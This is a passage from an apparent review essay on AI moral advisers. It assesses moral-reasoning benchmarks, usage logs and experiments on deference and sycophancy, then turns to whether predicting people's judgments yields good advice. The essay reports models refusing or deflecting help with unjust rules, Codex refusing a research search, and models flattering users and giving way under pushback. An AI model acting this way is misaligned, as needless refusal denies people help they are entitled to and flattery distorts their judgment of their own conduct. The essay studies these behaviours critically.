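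The scoring also favours thoroughness over usefulness. The leader of this expedition has minutes to decide, and the best advice might be "Turn back now, because you can't rescue Alex from higher up", but that answer would miss most of the criteria. Chiu and colleagues knew that longer answers score higher and published a second score that corrects for length.

A language model, GPT-oss-120b, marks each criterion "yes" or "no". Chiu and colleagues compared its marks with those of human experts on 7,176 decisions. Its lowest score in any category was 76 out of 100, on a measure that gives equal weight to the "yes" and "no" marks. Many individual marks are therefore wrong, though some of these errors should cancel out over thousands of criteria.

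The published results for 2025 models look poor. On average, the 14 models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 53% of those about identifying what matters and 48% of those about weighing considerations. Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same company, and skill at mathematics or programming did not predict the scores.

But these figures come from the models' thinking traces, the text a reasoning model produces before its answer. Companies often release only a summary of that text, which can omit steps that the rubric rewards. Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces satisfied only 32% of the criteria about identifying what matters and 27% of those about weighing. Yet its open-ended responses scored 75, the highest of 13 models, in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), which used the same philosophers' rubrics. The response score is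 more relevant to an adviser because users read the answer.

Chiu and colleagues also wrote rubrics for 150 cases in which the model must reason from a particular moral theory. Models averaged 66% for Kant's ethics and 65% for Bentham's utilitarianism, but 58% for Aristotle's ethics of character and 57% for a theory that treats morality as a bargain between self-interested people. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser is meant to apply whatever principles its user holds. If newer models show the same differences between theories, it would serve a utilitarian somewhat better than an Aristotelian.

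### The reply to MoReBench

Zhu and Lazar think that even a score of 70 on the written answers tells us little, because nobody knows what a philosopher would score. The philosophers wrote the marking schemes, and the models sat the exam. So they gave models the philosophers' task, asking them to write rubrics for 100 of the cases, and measured how much of each philosopher's rubric turned up in the model's:

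| Model | Share of the philosophers' rubric captured | Score for an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 81.2% | 54.4 |

They conclude that models can identify far more of what matters than their answers include. Part of this is surely right, because an answer to the traveller shouldn't list every consideration a philosopher could think of. Omitting one therefore doesn't prove that the model can't identify it.

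The lower half of the table gives reason for doubt, because Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Perhaps small, old models are nearly as good as philosophers at spotting moral considerations, which is roughly how Zhu and Lazar read the result. Or perhaps the measure is too easy. The marker now had to decide only whether the model's rubric expressed the same underlying point as the philosophers', rather than whether an answer met a criterion, and a broad item such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" might pass for many specific ones. Zhu and Lazar also ran a cruder check, using embeddings to compare rubrics in all 500 public cases, and found a close match for only 53.5% of the philosophers' points. That figure is probably too low, because embeddings miss matches when the wording differs, but the gap between 53.5% and 89% shows that the score depends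 heavily on what counts as the same point.

Zhu and Lazar's criticism that there is no human baseline is also only partly fair. Chiu and colleagues did have experts write 500-word answers to 30 of the cases, including some deliberately weak ones in the style of a middle-school pupil. Weak, middling and strong answers scored significantly differently on the rubrics. Two sets of strong answers, which argued for opposite conclusions, averaged 0.53 and 0.55. It is unclear whether the scale runs from 0 to 1, which would put the strong answers at about 54 out of 100 and well below the best models, or from −1 to 1, which would put them at about 77 and slightly above the best models.

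The new comparison lacks a human baseline because Zhu and Lazar compare models with philosophers but not philosophers with one another. The 89% result is extraordinary if a second philosopher, working alone, would capture only 70% of the first one's rubric, but less impressive if the second would capture 97%.

They also looked at unmatched points, those that one side raised and the other did not. In one case, Alex, a music journalist, is asked to write a tribute to a band whose singer faces credible accusations of misconduct. GPT-5.4's unmatched points included that the investigation was unfinished, that Alex's lifelong fandom might bias the decision, and that an editor could help. The philosopher's included that another journalist would probably write the piece if Alex refused, and that the rest of the band might be blameless. Across 100 such cases, 11 models together produced 2.26 times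 as many unmatched points as the philosophers, but most of the extra points were about framing the problem and reasoning carefully. On consequences, harms and benefits, the totals were about level, at 917 for the philosophers and 878 for the models. A good adviser would need to raise both kinds of point, and those the philosopher raised about Alex's case are harder to produce from a general checklist.

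### Whether the rubrics were too specific

Chiu and colleagues had told the philosophers to write rubric criteria that most good answers would meet. In the last part of the reply, Zhu and Lazar argue that 44% of the 11,450 public criteria break this rule. One requires an answer to say that refusing medication leaves the user's therapist with "an unclear path forward", which a good answer could easily omit. After GPT-5.4 rewrote the criteria they faulted and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

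The therapist criterion does look too narrow, but the same instructions also told the philosophers to make each criterion highly specific to its case, so they followed one instruction at the expense of another. The rewritten version requires an answer to address "the practical implications of declining medication", which almost any answer would do. On the new criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. A test that scores those two almost equally cannot help anyone choose between advisers, although the original criteria were not much better at separating them (69.7 against 73.0).

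Rescoring the experts' deliberately weak answers under the new criteria could settle whether the rewriting corrected the exam or only made it easier. If the scores of these weak answers also rise towards 90, the rewriting only made the exam easier.

In his essay on the moral abilities of frontier models, Lazar presents these results more boldly than his paper with Zhu does. He writes that moral competence about single cases in text is "either solved or solvable". The paper calls its claim bounded, says that rubrics cannot test whether a recommendation follows from the argument for it, and accepts that a model may do well on its tests and fail in messier settings. The essay also says that the researchers "tightened up" the philosophers' criteria, but the published examples show that they broadened them. It states without qualification that models are better than humans, including philosophers,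 at identifying what matters, although three models did worse at this than laypeople in his laboratory's second blind comparison. Lazar has a research programme to promote, and the papers are a better guide to its findings than the essay.

Even so, the reply considerably weakens the pessimistic reading of MoReBench. In their ordinary answers, the frontier models left out many points that they could produce when asked for a list. Someone with a hard decision could therefore ask for a list of considerations first and then for advice, though neither paper tested whether this would improve the advice.

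### From a value to a verdict

MoReBench gives an answer credit for naming and weighing considerations, whatever method the answer uses. Galatolo and colleagues built a narrower test, AMAeval, for moral assistants. It measures how well a model derives a precept for the case from an abstract value and checks an action's consequences against that precept, the two central steps of their scheme. For example, if loyalty requires the traveller to be at home for the mother's operation, the model has to judge whether a daily phone call is enough.

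OpenAI's GPT-4o and its mini version generated the cases and the lines of reasoning, some of them wrong on purpose, and people with at least graduate-level education rated the reasoning. Galatolo and colleagues then tested 18 openly available models from the Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen families, with up to 72 billion weights. Each model had to assess reasoning that already existed and write its own:

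| Task | Best result | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the derivation of a precept from a value (five options) | 42% | 20% |
| Judge the reasoning from a precept to a verdict (two options) | 71% | 50% |
| Write the derivation of a precept | 80% | – |
| Write the reasoning from a precept to a verdict | 98% | – |

The models were better at applying a precept than at deriving one. One would expect this, because deriving a precept requires considering the particular family and mother.

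The two results for written reasoning deserve less trust because a small model trained on the human ratings marked the reasoning. When Galatolo and colleagues tested this marking model, it agreed with the human ratings only 75% of the time. If it misjudged good and bad reasoning equally often, a model that always reasoned well would score about 75%. A score of 98% therefore suggests that the marking model is biased towards rating reasoning as good, either in general or because of something in the way these models write.

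The cases can also make the hard step look easier than it is. In the published example, a doctor has a dying patient who wants help to end their life, and the value is sanctity. The precept derived from it, to uphold the sanctity of life, almost restates the value. The example leaves out the hard question of what sanctity requires in this case.

AMAeval also leaves out closed models and all reasoning models, whose thinking Galatolo and colleagues compare to a stream of consciousness. It therefore does not measure the systems that most people consult in 2026. Its lasting contribution is to separate two steps that a single overall score would combine.

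### Judging from video

A model has to do more to pick out the relevant details from video than from text, because every frame contains many irrelevant ones. Only five of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey used anything other than text.

EgoNormia (Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model understands the physical and social norms of a situation shown in frames from a first-person video. According to Zhu and Lazar, the best models that could handle images scored far below people. Lazar objects that the test relies heavily on multiple-choice questions, which presuppose a right answer, and that his team found a lot of ambiguity in the data. If he is right, some of the models' errors may be defensible choices. But ambiguity alone would not explain why people did so much better unless they shared assumptions that the models lacked, and those assumptions may be what a test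 of social norms should measure.

Lazar and his colleagues made an alternative, NoRa. They annotated 190 first-person clips by hand, noting what matters in each, the reasons that follow from it, and how these might support a sensible course of action. A model has to produce its own analysis instead of choosing from a list. Lazar admits that NoRa has no human baseline, a fault he also finds in MoReBench, and he makes no definite claim about how well models do the task.

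His team is now training models on this kind of reasoning, using rubrics written by models and checked against the human ones. He suggests that if the data captures something real, the training should raise scores on NoRa. But learning one set of annotators' habits would also raise them, so higher scores alone won't show that the models judge situations better. Cases annotated by other people would be a better test.

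Poor results on video would not rule out a useful adviser, because most people will keep typing their problems into a chatbot. Those results matter more for a system like iSAGE, which is supposed to detect from a calendar or years of messages, without being told, that someone has stopped visiting their parents. That is harder than interpreting a video clip, which a researcher has already cut around the moment when something happened.

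### Rules that don't deserve obedience

A model can understand a moral problem and still give bad advice because its training discourages the right answer. Lazar tested one form of this problem with Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali in *Blind Refusal* (2026). They collected real requests from online forums, used them to generate many more, and asked models to help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by someone with no right to impose them, or open to a justified exception. An example would be the traveller asking how to get into the mother's care home on a Saturday if it allowed visits only on Tuesday mornings, for no reason anyone could give. The researchers also included control cases in which a model ought to refuse.

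Across 19,430 responses about rules that didn't deserve compliance, models gave usable help 24.6% of the time. Otherwise they refused outright or deflected, for example by offering sympathy or pointing to legal channels. They helped in 4.2% of the control cases, so they were not treating all rules alike. They helped most often (32.9%) when the authority was illegitimate, and least often (22.7%) when the rule was generally fine but the person had a good case for an exception. The traveller's requests would often be of that last kind.

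One might suspect that models refused because the information could be dangerous in other hands. The researchers used a separate check to pick out the cases without this problem, and models still refused 59.6% of the time. (Lazar's essay says that none of the cases involved any prospect of harm, which is hard to square with the need for such a check.)

The averages also hide large differences between companies. Lazar reports that the GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved respect. Grok was equally undiscriminating but tended to help, both with harmless requests and with many of the plainly harmful ones. Claude and Gemini were noticeably better at telling the cases apart, though they also sided with bad rules too often. He gives no figures for these comparisons and names model families rather than versions, so the differences may not hold for later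 releases.

Lazar blames the refusals on post-training, and for the GPT models he suspects OpenAI's Model Spec. This is plausible, because the same models can discuss unjust laws fluently when nobody is asking for help breaking one. But some of the caution may be reasonable, since the model has only the user's account and the care home's rule may be a response to a flu outbreak. A thoughtful friend might hesitate too, but would probably ask about the reason for the rule and then help. The researchers have yet to compare the models' refusals with what people on the forums would have said.

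Lazar describes roughly this kind of exchange from his early research for the study, soon after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, refused to look for forum posts about evading bad rules. Claude was also reluctant, but it explained its concerns and went ahead once he had answered them. If his answers were good, an adviser should behave this way, but a model that gives in to anyone who asks twice would have done the same.

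## Who asks AI for moral advice, and what the advice does to them

Researchers chose or wrote nearly all the questions in the tests so far. Finding out what people choose to ask requires looking at their conversations with chatbots, and the companies that run the chatbots have far more of these than anyone else.

### What conversation logs show

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) starts from a random sample of one million conversations with Claude in March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. An automated classifier identified 37,657 of these, or about 6%, as conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives.

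Few of these were openly about ethics. Health accounted for 27%, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and money for 11%. Ethics shared the remaining quarter with personal development, law, parenting and spirituality. The classifier therefore labelled less than 1.5% of all conversations as being about ethics, and probably much less.

But the labels don't identify a lot of the moral advice, because each conversation got only one label, for its most prominent topic. The traveller's question about flying home would probably count as a relationship question, and a nurse asking whether to report a colleague would count under careers. The classifier also left out questions asked in general terms, such as whether eating meat is wrong. On the other hand, most questions about a sore knee or a pension don't involve a moral question. So the share of conversations that involve moral advice can't be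 worked out from these categories.

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in early 2026. Even if only 1% of them asked for moral advice in a given week, that would be nine million people.

Surveys make use look much heavier. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly half of American adults under 30 have sought relationship advice from AI, and nearly a third of US teenagers talk to it instead of to people for "serious conversations". These figures are compatible with Anthropic's 6%, because someone who asked about a breakup once and otherwise uses a chatbot for coursework would count in the survey as having sought advice, but that one conversation would barely affect the share in Anthropic's logs.

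*Values in the Wild*, an earlier Anthropic study, counted 3,307 distinct values that Claude expressed across more than 300,000 conversations. Claude resisted the user in only about 3% of the conversations. The percentage alone doesn't show whether this is because most people ask for nothing objectionable or because the model goes along with too much.

Logs also don't record what happens after a conversation ends. In the guidance study, 22% of people mentioned having sought help elsewhere, and some said they were asking Claude because they couldn't afford a professional. But Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from a transcript whether the answer changed anyone's mind, whom they would have asked instead, or what they did next. The sample covers only Claude's users, who are not typical of the population. Another Claude model classified the conversations, and staff checked only a small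 part of its work by hand.

### Religious people and chatbots

Zheng and colleagues found that religious people do seek moral advice from chatbots, even though they have clergy and scripture to consult and Pope Leo XIV has warned against relying on AI as an oracle. The two surveys covered 348 Americans in March 2025 and 347 in September. Participants reported how often they prayed, attended services and sought moral advice from a chatbot, each on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more).

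Each extra point of religious practice was associated with about a third of a point more on the chatbot scale, and adjusting for age, education, income, social status and politics barely changed this. The link is modest, with religious practice accounting for about a tenth of the variation in how often people ask.

To look for an explanation, the researchers used mediation analysis, which splits an association into parts that run through other factors:

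total = direct part + *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …

Here *a* is how much a factor rises with each point of religious practice, and *b* is how much chatbot use rises with each point of that factor, with the other factors held fixed. The main factor was how often people sought moral advice from 13 non-religious, non-AI sources. In the first survey its *a* was 0.256 and its *b* was 0.882, which multiply to 0.226, out of a total of about 0.32. Seeing chatbots as a moral authority contributed another 0.067, and the direct part was close to zero. In the second survey the same two factors mattered most, but a direct part of 0.106 remained.

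Religious people seem to ask chatbots for moral advice more often because they ask everyone for it more often. They were also more likely to believe that moral questions have objective answers, but that belief had no detectable connection with using chatbots for advice.

The surveys can't establish causes, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants answered all the questions in one sitting, and the main explanatory factor was measured on the same frequency scale as the outcome. People who tend to pick high numbers would pick them for praying, asking friends and asking chatbots, producing some of this pattern without any real difference in behaviour. Participants also decided for themselves what counted as moral advice and which chatbot they had in mind. The researchers still conclude that believers may be receptive to AI "because of" their religiosity, which is more than the data support.

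Believers who do ask may get answers that ignore their faith. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports on three studies from a group of universities, which found that AI systems systematically sideline religious perspectives on subjects such as grief, forgiveness and marriage. They also found that the systems subtly steer people who ask about conversion towards some faiths and away from others. If the traveller considers visiting their mother a religious duty, an adviser that discusses only emissions and family feeling leaves out something they care about.

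### Why people adopt a chatbot's judgment

In a well-known 2023 experiment, Krügel and colleagues gave participants ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save several in a trolley case. ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent, so the researchers could show participants advice for either side. Participants' judgments moved towards whichever advice they had read, though they denied that it had influenced them.

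In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) investigated whether this happens with ordinary decisions and, above all, why. Moral deference means adopting a moral judgment because an adviser holds it, without grasping the reasons. The traveller defers, for example, if they take the train only because a friend recommended it. If the friend points out that the night train arrives before breakfast, the traveller can judge that reason for themselves.

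The experiments used everyday dilemmas. In one, you have promised to sell an old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then find that you could get $300 online. Participants in Britain marked what you should do on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one). In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice, written by GPT-4o, for either the selfish or the altruistic option. The researchers told them that the advice came from either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a doctorate. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no difference to this effect, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

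The second experiment tested whether an adviser's record affects how far its advice moves people. The 490 participants first gave their own answers, then used a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o instructed to be either helpful or useless. The useless version told someone whose teammates were shirking to try interpretive dance and buy at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated its advice −33 on average, against 38 for the helpful version. Then both versions gave the same sensible-sounding advice on a dilemma. By the fitted model's estimate, selfish advice moved people nearly 18 points towards the selfish option, whichever version they had used.

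This is less alarming than it looks, because participants could see that the last piece of advice was far better than the earlier ones. After they read it, their average rating of the useless version rose to about zero. Like the biologist who learned of a real mistake from a colleague's joke, they could reasonably accept a good point from an unreliable source.

The third experiment therefore changed the reasons. AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to all 663 participants, but justified it in one of three ways:

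| What came with the recommendation | Average change in answers |
|---|---|
| Plausible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for | about 10 points more selfish |
| No reasons, only a restatement of the dilemma | 7 points more selfish |
| Absurd reasons, such as laptops feeling underappreciated | 7 points less selfish |

(The 10 is calculated from the published averages, assuming groups of equal size.) The difference in effect between advice with plausible reasons and advice with no reasons was not statistically significant, even though participants could tell the two apart. They agreed much more strongly that the advice contained good reasons when it did.

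Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it. They think absurd reasons fail because they make people suspect that something has gone wrong, while good reasons add little because people were already willing to accept the recommendation. In a separate experiment with a trolley-type dilemma, Krügel and colleagues (2026) also found that a short justification did not make ChatGPT's advice more persuasive.

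This is a plausible account of how people read advice, but the evidence for deference is weaker than it seems. The reason to sell the laptop online is that it brings in another $100. Even the version with "no reasons" repeated both prices, so people could work this out for themselves. The recommendation may have prompted them to take that reason more seriously, in which case they were responding to a reason. The experiment might also have missed a small effect. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in people's final answers, or roughly eight points, and the gap here was about three. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but it could still have missed a true difference of three points.

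A better test would use a dilemma with a decisive consideration that few people think of unaided. If participants changed their judgments only when the adviser mentioned that consideration, they would be following the reason. If they changed their judgments just as much when the adviser left it out, that would be much stronger evidence of deference.

AI can also influence people's views when they haven't asked for advice. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which an AI writing assistant shifted users' opinions on social issues by suggesting biased completions to their sentences. Asking these users whether they follow a chatbot's advice would not have revealed the influence, because they weren't seeking advice.

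### Advice that takes the user's side

In the laptop experiments, the advice could go against what people already thought. A more common worry about chatbots is that they tell users what they want to hear. Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, March 2026) studied social sycophancy, their term for affirming a user's actions, views or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting what the user literally says, for example by telling someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them.

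They gave questions to 11 models, including GPT-4o, versions of Claude and Gemini, and openly available models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Another language model judged each answer, and the researchers calculated

endorsement rate = answers that explicitly affirm the action / all answers that explicitly affirm it or decline to

| Questions | Number | People's rate | Models' average rate |
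|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Posts from "Am I the Asshole?" where commenters blamed the poster | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | – | 47% |

According to the paper, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure seems to be the average of the three gaps (48, 51 and 47), so it is best read as 49 percentage points. The 87% in the table also assumes this.

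The 51% figure has attracted the most attention, but it is hard to interpret on its own. The researchers picked posts where the verdict had gone against the poster, so the human rate is zero. A model that chose between the two verdicts at random would side with the poster half the time without flattering anyone. To show flattery with Reddit posts, the researchers would also need posts where commenters had cleared the poster, to test whether models wrongly blame posters less often than they wrongly clear them. Russo and colleagues found some evidence of a lean in the user's favour, as GPT models usually answered "acceptable" when Reddit commenters were evenly split. Responses to the general advice questions also suggest this lean.

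The other two rates also leave out most of the answers, because they count only those that took an explicit stand. For a typical model, that was 885 of the 3,027 answers to general questions and 1,432 of the 6,560 answers about harmful acts. The 47% rate for harmful acts therefore means that models explicitly endorsed only about one in ten of all the statements, which is still far too many. Cheng and colleagues would reply that staying neutral can be a kind of approval, and they did find that people often took "neutral" answers that way.

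Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested what such answers do to people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts where Reddit commenters had blamed the user. They read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or criticised it. In the last experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model for eight turns, after the researchers had set the model up either to take their side or not to. All then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise put things right. The table shows the average rating after affirming replies minus the average after critical ones:

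| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for people's own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about those. A single conversation still raised participants' average belief that they were right by 25% and lowered their willingness to make amends by 10%. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirming ones. The letters are the study's closest measure of behaviour, but their analysis was exploratory and nobody had to send one.

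People rated affirming replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, reported more trust in the adviser's ability and integrity, and were more inclined to return to it. Many called the affirming models "objective", "fair" or "honest". Labelling a reply as human raised people's trust in it but did not change how much it influenced them, and the philosopher's name had the same effect in the laptop experiments. People's stated opinion of an adviser is therefore a poor guide to how much it sways them.

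The effect may occur because affirming replies were much less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Someone who has quarrelled with their sister and hears only about their own needs has less reason to call her.

The experiments compare approval with criticism and have no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. The effect can fairly be called harmful in the imagined conflicts, because independent judges had blamed the user. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault. Some participants may have been in the right, and a critical model that talked them into apologising would have given them bad advice. The live experiment is therefore better evidence that a chatbot can change how people see their own conduct than that the change was for the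 worse.

This preference helps explain why training on people's ratings makes models sycophantic. It is also another reason to be cautious about the blind comparisons with human advice, because judges could reward an answer for being agreeable.

Newer models may flatter less. In Anthropic's logs, an automated grader found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations accounted for about a third of all cases. One common form was agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. Users pushed back more often about relationships than about other topics, and sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. This fits the earlier experiments in which models gave way to pressure.

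Anthropic then built training exercises around the kinds of pushback that had made Claude give in. It tested the next models by having them continue real conversations in which an older version had already flattered the user, which makes it harder to change course. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that many things change between versions, so the exercises may not be the reason.

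The gap between Anthropic's 9% and the 51% for Reddit posts doesn't show that the problem has mostly gone away. Every one of those posts came from someone whom commenters had blamed, while many of Anthropic's conversations were about medication or debt and gave the model little to flatter. Anthropic also used its own product to grade its own product. The grader had the same one-sided account as the model, so it could detect unearned confidence but couldn't tell who had been in the right.

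### Seeing the adviser as a moral agent

People might rely more on a chatbot if they saw it as a moral agent, a being that can tell right from wrong and act on its own decisions. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied what is associated with this perception in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*. They asked 758 people to read moral dilemmas relevant to young adults, imagine consulting a chatbot about them, and rate the chatbot.

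People who found the chatbot more human-like or alive were more likely to think that it had intentions and acted on its own, which in turn made them more likely to credit it with moral capability. Once the analysis accounted for this impression of independence, the direct link between a human-like manner and moral capability disappeared. People also credited a likeable or intelligent chatbot with moral capability, but without thinking it any more independent. So people may trust an AI adviser either because it seems to have a mind of its own or because it seems intelligent and likeable.

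The survey asked people to imagine conversations with a chatbot and found correlations among the impressions they reported together. Someone who thinks well of chatbots may rate them highly on everything. The survey therefore can't show that making a chatbot sound more human causes people to see it as a moral agent, let alone that they would then follow its advice.

Cheng and colleagues' first experiment provides a partial check, because it randomly varied whether the chatbot's style was warm or machine-like. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A chatbot's manner may affect what users think of it but have little effect on what they conclude about their own quarrel. If so, making chatbots sound more mechanical would do little to counter the effects of flattery.

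Most chatbots don't sound mechanical, and in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) argue that asking one for a moral judgment itself encourages the mistaken idea that it is human. For example, Jason wears a dirty T-shirt to his nephew's birthday party, his sister-in-law gets angry, and he asks a chatbot who was wrong. People normally ask questions they think the listener can answer, so Jason is assuming that the chatbot can make a moral judgment. In Ayad and Mitra's view, moral judgment requires a human life among other people, so he is treating the chatbot as human without realising it. Many users seem at ease with such conversations. Ayad and Mitra cite an OpenAI experiment in which over half of respondents were more comfortable sharing some things with ChatGPT than with other people.

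To see whether models correct this assumption, they had GPT-4.1 Mini write 690 questions like Jason's, based on Reddit posts that had divided commenters, and asked four models to answer them. None refused or said it couldn't judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict 65% of the time and used words such as "I" or "we" in 84% of its answers. GPT-4.1 Mini used such words in only 12%, but wrote in a warmer style. It and the two Llama models more often commented on the situation without giving a verdict.

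The argument depends on the claim that only a human can make moral judgments. Someone who rejects that claim can ask a chatbot who was wrong without imagining a person at the other end, much as people consult an etiquette book. The measurements are also open to question. To detect human-like thinking, the researchers counted words such as "think" and "know", even when they described other people. An answer that explained what the sister-in-law probably felt would therefore score as more humanising, but the affirming replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments lacked just this kind of explanation. A chatbot trained to avoid such words might look safer on this measure and give Jason worse advice.

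### Whether people act better afterwards

None of these experiments measured what people did afterwards. Landes and colleagues recorded answers about what someone should do with a laptop, and Cheng and colleagues recorded intentions and letters. People often intend to apologise and don't, or apologise badly. Anthropic mentions a study by the UK AI Security Institute which found that people are very likely to adopt AI guidance, whether the stakes are low or high. This suggests that the advice still influences people after the chat ends. But adopting it improves their conduct only if it is better than what they would have done anyway.

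Researchers can follow up with people after they talk to an AI. Landes and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which short conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, with no significant change in that reduction two months later. But conspiracy theories are easier to study than moral advice, because researchers can check people's beliefs against the facts.

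A similar study of moral advice could recruit people facing a real decision and randomly assign them to discuss it with a chatbot, with a friend or with nobody. A few months later, researchers would ask what they did and whether they still think it was right. They would also need to ask the other people involved, since a traveller with a flattering adviser might be content with a decision that hurt their mother. Anthropic has suggested interviewing people after they receive guidance from Claude, which would be a first step. Interviews without a comparison group would show what people did with the advice, but not whether they would have done better without it.

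## Whether predicting moral judgments amounts to giving good advice

Much of the evidence for artificial moral advisers shows that models agree with people. But a traveller deciding whether to fly home wants advice, and it takes an argument to get from agreement to advice. The argument could run as follows:

1. The model accurately predicts which acts people judge to be right.
2. Acts that people judge to be right usually are right.
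3. So the model usually picks out the right act.
4. Anything that picks out the right act, and tells people which one it is, gives good advice.
5. So the model gives good advice.

Even if models predicted judgments on divisive cases more accurately than they do, treating those predictions as good advice would still assume that common judgments are correct and that good advice means giving the correct answer. A designer who wants the adviser to serve its user's own values can have it predict what is right by that user's standards instead. This avoids relying on popular opinion, but it requires the user's standards to be steady enough to predict.

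### Common judgments can be wrong

If a model perfectly predicted the opinions of free citizens in a slave-owning society, a farmer who asked it whether he may buy a slave would get the answer yes. That would be monstrous advice, even though it accurately predicted what those citizens thought. Delphi's critics made a similar point when they compared its verdicts to a poll.

Leaving enslaved people out of the sample partly explains the result, since they would have answered differently. But including them would change the result only if there were enough of them, and slavery would be just as wrong if only one person in fifty were enslaved.

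A better reply is that an adviser can start from common judgments and correct them for ignorance and bias. Giubilini and Savulescu wanted their adviser to be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent when applying its user's principles, and a designer could require the same of an adviser that starts from public opinion. In the farmer's case, the adviser would begin by predicting that people will approve of the purchase. It would then identify the factual beliefs behind that approval, perhaps that enslaved people are content, and predict what people would think without them. Next, it would check whether people would still approve if they didn't know which side of the sale they would be on. Finally, it would compare the approval with other judgments that the same people hold firmly, such as that it is cruel to take a child from its mother. If these conflict, the adviser should reject the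 approval, because it depends on a false belief and a profit.

A current language model can write out all of these steps, but it is then predicting what people would judge if they were informed and impartial. No researcher has ratings from such people, so a model's close agreement with the ratings of actual people is no evidence that its corrected judgments are good.

The correction also needs a standard for telling a bias from a legitimate reason. Landes and colleagues' *Rage Against the Authority Machines* gives an example of biased judgment in which someone donates to a charity in their own country because its cause moves them, although the money would do more good elsewhere. A person who thinks we owe more to our compatriots would not call that a bias. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, find the same difficulty in the moral filters that Giubilini and Savulescu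 proposed. A filter against racial discrimination might block a user who wants to favour minority-owned businesses, and a filter against all violence would forbid tackling an armed attacker.

Liu and colleagues also describe an inconsistency between blame and praise that may not need correcting. When people blame someone, they attend mainly to whether the person caused the harm, whether they meant to, and how bad it was, but when they praise someone, they attend more to the motive. Most people assume that praise and blame work in the same way, so a user might ask an adviser to judge both by the same criteria. Liu and colleagues think this would be a mistake, because blame is meant to punish and praise to build relationships.

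Requiring moral judgments to be calm and consistent doesn't provide the missing standard. A slave owner could be calm and sincerely accept that, if he had been born to a slave, he should have been one too. To reject his view, the adviser needs a moral premise, such as that everyone's suffering counts. This doesn't defeat the reply, since human reformers also needed such premises and could find them in what their neighbours already believed about cruelty and families. But accurately predicting opinion only gives the adviser beliefs to start from, and the quality of its advice then depends on the premise and the reasoning.

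### When reasonable people disagree

Slavery is easy to judge in hindsight, but Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people can disagree on most moral questions above a certain level of complexity. They conclude that, outside extreme cases, researchers should stop looking for a correct answer to score models against.

Combining many people's judgments doesn't produce one either. Different methods of combining them give different results, and the combined view may contradict itself. Suppose the traveller asks three friends, each of whom thinks the traveller should fly only if a visit is owed and flying is the only way to make it:

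| | Do you owe your mother a visit this month? | Is flying the only way to make it? | Should you fly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First friend | yes | yes | yes |
| Second friend | yes | no | no |
| Third friend | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each friend in this invented example has consistent views, but the majority views contradict one another. If a model predicted the majority view on every question, its answers would be that the traveller owes the visit, that only a plane will get them there, and that they should not fly.

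Snoswell and colleagues propose that we ask of an adviser what we ask of one another in a society where people disagree, which is to be reasonable. The idea comes from Rawls. They give a reasonable adviser four marks:

- Its verdicts fall within an acceptable range.
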